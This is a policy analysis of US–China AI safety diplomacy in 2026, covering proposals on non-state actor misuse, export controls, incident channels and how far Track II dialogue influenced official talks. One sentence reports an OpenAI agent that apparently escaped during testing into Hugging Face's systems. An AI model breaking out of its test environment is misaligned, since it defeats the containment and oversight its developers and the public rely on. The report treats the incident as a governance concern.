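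R. David Edelman, the American delegate, was more doubtful about international organisations. People at a UN conference in Geneva had told him that AI needed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He replied on the Brookings podcast that no state has a monopoly on AI, which is largely a private-sector invention, and that intergovernmental bodies generally exclude companies. He added that if national governments struggle to keep up with the technology, international organisations might struggle more. He therefore expected US–China talks to stay at the forefront. Zheng also wanted the two countries to move first, so the disagreement is mainly about how much the UN could add afterwards. Bilateral talks would be faster but would leave out countries where an attacker might find a computer or a laboratory.

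### Restricting access and protecting development

The four essays agree that AI can increase the harm small groups do, that the two leading AI powers should act, and that some uses need limits. Their clearest common ground is guardrails on biological and chemical outputs, which Chan proposed and Qi listed among his first steps. Zheng also wanted safeguards against biological misuse.

The delegations differ on how far to restrict access to AI beyond those uses. Chan and O'Hanlon wrote mainly about stopping dangerous users, while both Chinese authors also warned against broad restrictions on the technology itself. Qi opposed "broad limitations on capability diffusion", and Zheng rejected "comprehensive technology denial regimes" in favour of preventing the most catastrophic uses. Only Qi linked his objection to development, adding that many developing countries are more exposed to cybercrime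 and misinformation but less able to respond, so cooperation should give them technical help.

Zheng's position differs slightly between the two languages. In the English version, he wanted to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous AI capabilities and "enabling inputs". In the Chinese version, which CISS published in March, he wrote of restricting the most dangerous and uncontrollable *uses*. The difference may only be due to editing, but controls on access could cover chips and whole models, while controls on use could leave both freely available.

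The division does not follow nationality exactly. In the same CISS report, Sun Chenghao proposed putting highly capable models and key equipment under multilateral export controls. He also wanted cloud companies to check the identity of customers who train large models. He acknowledged that current export controls mainly serve technological competition, but thought they also helped keep capable models from unidentified users.

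Chinese resistance to broad controls stems partly from suspicion of American motives. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the country's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Some American proposals do treat Chinese AI as the threat. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and that the Energy Department set up a classified programme to test them. These measures might find weaknesses that criminals could exploit, but they would also make it harder to persuade Beijing that safety rules are separate from its rivalry with Washington.

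### Hackers with state backing

Qi observed that the state and non-state domains are "not insulated from one another". He meant that models, data and skilled people cross borders, and that private companies stand between government regulators and users. He concluded that governments need help from industry and researchers, as they do in detecting disease outbreaks. Hackers who work for a government or have its protection are a harder case of the same overlap, but Qi did not discuss them.

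In the CISS report, the military lawyer Li Qiang counted companies, universities and loose alliances of hackers as non-state actors. He cited a Canadian government bulletin on the many such groups that had joined cyber operations on both sides of the war in Ukraine. In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, Tromblay (2025) accused Beijing of coordinating intelligence agencies and nominally private firms to steal American technology.

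A government that uses a hacking group has little interest in stopping it. It could support rules against "malicious non-state actors" while insisting that the group was not one, or that it knew nothing about the group. A government that merely tolerates a group might give it up if the political damage grew. The two countries tried to deal with this problem in 2015, when they promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial advantage. Kimmel called the pledge short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

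The shared interest is probably stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, because a government may consider a hacking group useful and controllable, while a contagious pathogen could reach the government's own population. But biology may be harder to discuss. Edelman said Chinese experts were among those worried about bioterrorism, but called it "a pretty tall order" for Trump and Xi to discuss something so sensitive. Hass thought that cyber threats, including those to critical infrastructure, were the most pressing subject for official talks.

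An agreement could avoid arguments over who counts as a non-state actor by defining the forbidden act instead. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggested protected categories of critical infrastructure and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. A list that ruled out attacks on hospitals would apply whether the attacker was a criminal or a contractor. But each government would then be promising to limit its own conduct, and the other would want to verify that it did.

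### The case against cooperation

The broadest published objection comes from Force Distance Times (2024), in an article on the website of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. It argued that cooperation with the Chinese Communist Party had "consistently not only failed, but also generated direct blowback", and that China had stolen technology, passed it to its military and damaged public goods it had promised to protect. On this view, even a real shared fear of terrorists would not justify working together, because Beijing would use the cooperation for other ends. In May 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, made a similar objection to official AI talks, telling Semafor they would probably involve intellectual property theft.

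Kimmel reported a narrower argument from American hawks, that long negotiations often suit China because they delay changes to the status quo, and that the two sides may use the same words differently. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats as well as protecting users. An article in China-US Focus found a related problem, that each government first asks whether a proposal would help the other.

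According to Hass and Chan's interview, both countries are potential targets. This explains why China might want fewer AI-assisted attacks, but not why it wouldn't exploit the cooperation. Chan addressed that risk better at the Brookings event in October 2026, when he proposed starting with "selective sharing". The governments would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. The United States would lose little if China misused that information.

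The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington research institute, also favoured a narrow conversation about extreme misuse and thought a grand bargain was neither realistic nor desirable. It offered some evidence that both sides are now concerned about extreme risks. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's.

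These answers meet the sceptics' objection for small exchanges. They are less convincing for the details that would help most in catching an attacker, because those details would also reveal the most to a rival. Xiao thought the main obstacles were political and asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. An American sceptic could see that request as the kind of concession China seeks from talks.

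### An expert panel

Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Kimmel asked 13 practitioners to rate 12 possible topics for official AI safety talks from 1 to 5, both for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Seven of the practitioners were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked in Track II dialogues or AI safety.

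Risks specific to non-state actors were among the four topics with the best combined ratings. The others were nuclear risk, biosecurity controls on models, and the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that AI might enable. The last two overlap heavily with the non-state topic, since much of the worry about them concerns terrorists.

Both groups broadly considered the topics valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful about progress. They rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. They rated the topic of misuse by non-state actors no higher than 50%. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

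With so few participants, one or two different answers could have changed the ranking. Kimmel also found the participants through his own contacts and their referrals, and all the former officials were American, so the ratings are weak evidence of what Chinese officials would accept.

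## From unofficial proposals to government talks, May to December 2026

In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that new AI talks with China would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors. By November he was instead describing the talks as being about AI incidents, the testing of models and human control of military decisions.

### The Beijing summit

On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander called this the turning point for the movement to restart official talks. Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations so they could repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese institutions therefore faced the same danger as American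 ones but had less help defending against it.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14–15 May. In a CNBC interview there, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent announced a protocol on AI safety and said the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead". MacCarthy and Schonander quote him saying the protocol would "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He also ranked the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

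Bessent's aim was close to the common interest that Kahl had named and Chan had argued for, but his method was different. Chan wanted companies to limit what their models would do for any user, while Bessent spoke of keeping the models out of the wrong hands, which is hardly possible with Chinese models that anyone can download.

China's foreign ministry announced only that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which could refer to almost any safety problem. The public case for talks specifically about non-state actors therefore came from the American side. Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18.

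### Advice over the summer

CISS released a collection of essays in June and presented it as a contribution to the coming talks. Xiao Qian and colleagues drew on the sessions with Brookings. In an essay written before Trump's visit, Xiao warned that small groups or even individuals might gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. She recommended channels for communicating about major AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. Sun Chenghao listed AI's potential to help terrorist organisations alongside biosecurity, deepfakes and loss of control over advanced systems. He wanted the two countries to develop a way of grading such risks that others could also accept, and hoped they would come to see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. Xiao and Sun both treated misuse by non-state actors as one danger among several.

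Edelman was more direct in his conversation with Hass in Geneva, which Brookings released on 1 July. He had just appeared on stage with Xiao at a United Nations conference. He said that both countries clearly worried about AI capabilities "falling into the hands of non-state actors", whether for biological weapons or for hacking, and that the dialogue rested on mutual interest because the governments did not trust each other. Hass thought the presidents had raised expectations on purpose, since they knew in May that they would meet again in September and would not have drawn so much attention to AI unless they wanted some progress by then.

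Two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander raised concerns in a Brookings article about who would attend. They said the 2024 meeting in Geneva had gone wrong because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They proposed exchanging methods at regular meetings of government specialists, who would cover a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

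They disagreed with Paul Triolo, an industry analyst who thought the talks could create a mechanism for managing crises, with red lines on matters such as cyber operations, model theft and use by non-state actors. They thought this was too ambitious for the next phase, but allowed for a promise to contact the other side about urgent developments between meetings, which is close to what the governments agreed in September.

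Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, started from a similar position. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce AI risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and any binding agreement would be a bonus. He thought talks would be useful even without trust. The Americans could not take Chinese officials' word that they took a risk seriously, but a detailed conversation would often show whether the officials had thought the problem through.

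Sheehan also addressed the worry that safety talks would help a rival. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he wrote, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. He acknowledged that working out how to test for a dangerous ability may also reveal how to build it. In such cases he would limit the talks to general approaches to testing. He opposed any bargain in which China offered safety measures in exchange for looser chip controls.

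Xiao gave non-state actors more prominence on 3 September than she had in June. She called preventing their misuse of AI the "first and perhaps most promising area" for the official talks, ahead of malfunctions and of broader social risks such as unemployment, though she thought the social risks might be the least politically sensitive subject. She suggested starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse, and adding cooperation against fraud and deepfakes.

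She also criticised her own government for not publicly setting out a clear agenda, which left the Americans to shape much of it. Chinese officials had shown signs of interest in the subject. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had urged countries to "prevent abuses and malicious use" of AI, and the chair's statement called for cooperation against its abuse by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal networks. But these appeals were addressed to the whole world and did not commit China to anything with the United States.

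### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. According to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026), an Associated Press report, he proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and more openness between the world's two leading AI powers. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues. On 24 September, Chinese state television reported that the country's commerce ministry had called this the two sides' first dialogue on AI.

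During the state visit, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese summary of the talks cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). This was the closest the Chinese side came in September to the aim Bessent stated in May, although "misuse and abuse" could also cover misuse by governments and companies.

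The two governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used nearly the same sentences but wrote "AI" instead of "SI" throughout. The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

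"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an order replacing the older term. The new dialogue was therefore not limited to future machines that surpass humans. The White House also said that both countries had agreed to use the new name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but China kept using the old one.

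Neither government mentioned non-state actors when describing the dialogue or the channel. The new subject was "incidents", a wider category that would presumably include an attack by criminals using an AI model, but also an accident with no malicious user. Xiao had described one such accident a few weeks earlier, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open Chinese model helped to contain it.

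Neither government explained the change. The wider term may have suited both, because officials can report an incident without first agreeing on whether the hackers work for a state. It also moves attention from prevention to response. Bessent had spoken in May of stopping dangerous users from obtaining models, whereas a channel for incidents is used only after something has gone wrong.

Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested that the arrangement reflected the American preference for a narrow focus on safety and warnings, whereas China had favoured broader, multilateral rules. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesman, did not address the comparison, Sputnik's Chinese service (2026) reported. He said China wanted to keep talking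 to the United States and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

Trump himself soon appeared less interested in cooperation. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that he had rejected such calls while announcing a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies.

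Around the same time Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, published a preview of the November talks, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China–US AI dialogue in November will discuss"). Its author had spoken to core participants in US–China Track II talks and to people connected with the Chinese negotiators. The preview listed three likely topics. The countries would work out how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control; decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information; and bring more countries into the discussion. Its examples of incidents were models that slip out of control or escape, and it did not mention terrorists or criminals.

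At the Brookings event that month, Chan called for "selective sharing" and Lewis rejected an arms-control model. Both positions are compatible, up to a point, with the modest exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander wanted. However, Chan expected the sharing to lead to negotiations over what each government must disclose, while MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the dialogue to avoid negotiation.

Bessent gave his fullest account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also mentioned the agreement on a direct channel for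 serious incidents, and warned against "illusions" about the countries' differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not show who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety but did not describe any. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, the kind of step Xiao had asked both governments to avoid before a dialogue.

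The next day, Bessent gave CNBC two versions of the agreement, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that use AI. In the other, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would leave smaller operations uncovered. He also said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead. He was still concerned about misuse, but now presented it as a reason to outcompete China. When he spoke of a "robust discussion" of non-proliferation in Shenzhen, he meant nuclear weapons, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Had 'Robust Discussion' on Nuclear Non-Proliferation at APEC Summit* (2026).

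Whether the promised November exchange took place depends on what the governments meant by it. A Yonhap report in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took it to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. If so, the exchange took place and produced an understanding about human control of military AI. Yuyuan Tantian had expected a more technical exchange in which officials would settle how to grade risks and report incidents, but Bessent's account mentions no such session. Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that when a reporter asked in October when the first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend, China's foreign ministry referred the question to another department.

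Countering non-state actors was thus no longer the declared purpose of the talks. The subject could still come up in discussions of incidents or model testing. The presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Chan's three measures and the official agreements

| Chan's proposal | Official position by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common safety guidelines | Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices; BigGo Finance reported "minimum guardrails" without details | Partly taken up, at most |
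| Sharing information about attempted misuse | No announced arrangement | Absent |
| Emergency channels | Agreement on a channel for AI incidents | Taken up in principle |

An exchange of testing practices is closer to what Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander recommended than to Chan's guidelines. It could help Chinese and American companies find the same weaknesses in their models. But each country would still decide for itself what a model must refuse to do, so safety arbitrage would remain possible. The guardrails from Shenzhen might limit it if they apply to the models companies release to the public.

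The second measure is missing because a notice about a serious incident is different from a report of attempted misuse. A user who asks for help with a pathogen and is refused has caused no harm, so the request would probably not meet any threshold for an incident.

The channel is the clearest match, but it may work differently from the one Chan described. EconoTimes summarised Bessent's plan as letting either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Chan wanted the victim of an attack to be able to ask the other government who was responsible. In the bank attack example, Beijing might have nothing to report because it might not know that anyone had used a Chinese model, so the Americans would need to be able to ask first and expect an answer. Chan also wanted officials to use the line routinely in quiet periods, but neither government's text includes this.

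### Evidence of influence

The most direct claim that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue influenced governments concerns the official talks in Geneva in 2024. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the dialogue's meetings "helped lay the groundwork" for those talks, but it cites no official or document in support. It also credits the dialogue with a "common understanding" of the risks from non-state actors. That description is generous, because the dialogue's essays were individually signed and their authors disagreed about what to do.

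The claims of influence are weaker for 2026. Bessent did not credit the dialogue in his reported remarks, and Edelman claimed only that such talks can supply ideas. The deniability Edelman valued also makes any influence hard to trace, since an official who borrows an idea from a private meeting has little reason to say so.

The dialogue may have had some effect, since its delegates worked on misuse by non-state actors over the winter, before Bessent adopted a similar aim in May. But the Mythos announcement in April could explain his interest by itself. By early May, as MacCarthy and Schonander noted, newspaper columnists, a former American diplomat and several academics were all calling for US–China cooperation on AI risks. Hotlines between rival powers are also an old idea, so an official could have proposed one without reading Chan.

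A more specific resemblance would be better evidence, and there is one possible case. The February meeting in Munich had covered non-state actors, the meaning of "loss of control" and the ranking of AI risks. Yuyuan Tantian's preview of the November talks contains close versions of the last two topics but does not include non-state actors, the subject of Chan's proposals. Its author had interviewed Track II participants, so the resemblance may reflect what those participants hoped for rather than what the negotiators had planned.

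The Shenzhen understanding about military decisions is similarly hard to trace to the dialogue. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had endorsed human oversight of AI weapons as early as 2020, but Biden and Xi adopted a version of the principle for nuclear weapons in 2024, and Trump's officials may simply have extended it.

Other people were also proposing the parts of Chan's plan that the governments came closest to adopting. Testimony from a serving official with no stake in the dialogue, or a dated briefing paper containing a delegate's proposal, would help to distinguish influence from coincidence. So would a government text that included something specific to the dialogue, such as a definition from its glossaries or Chan's plan for sharing records of attempted misuse.
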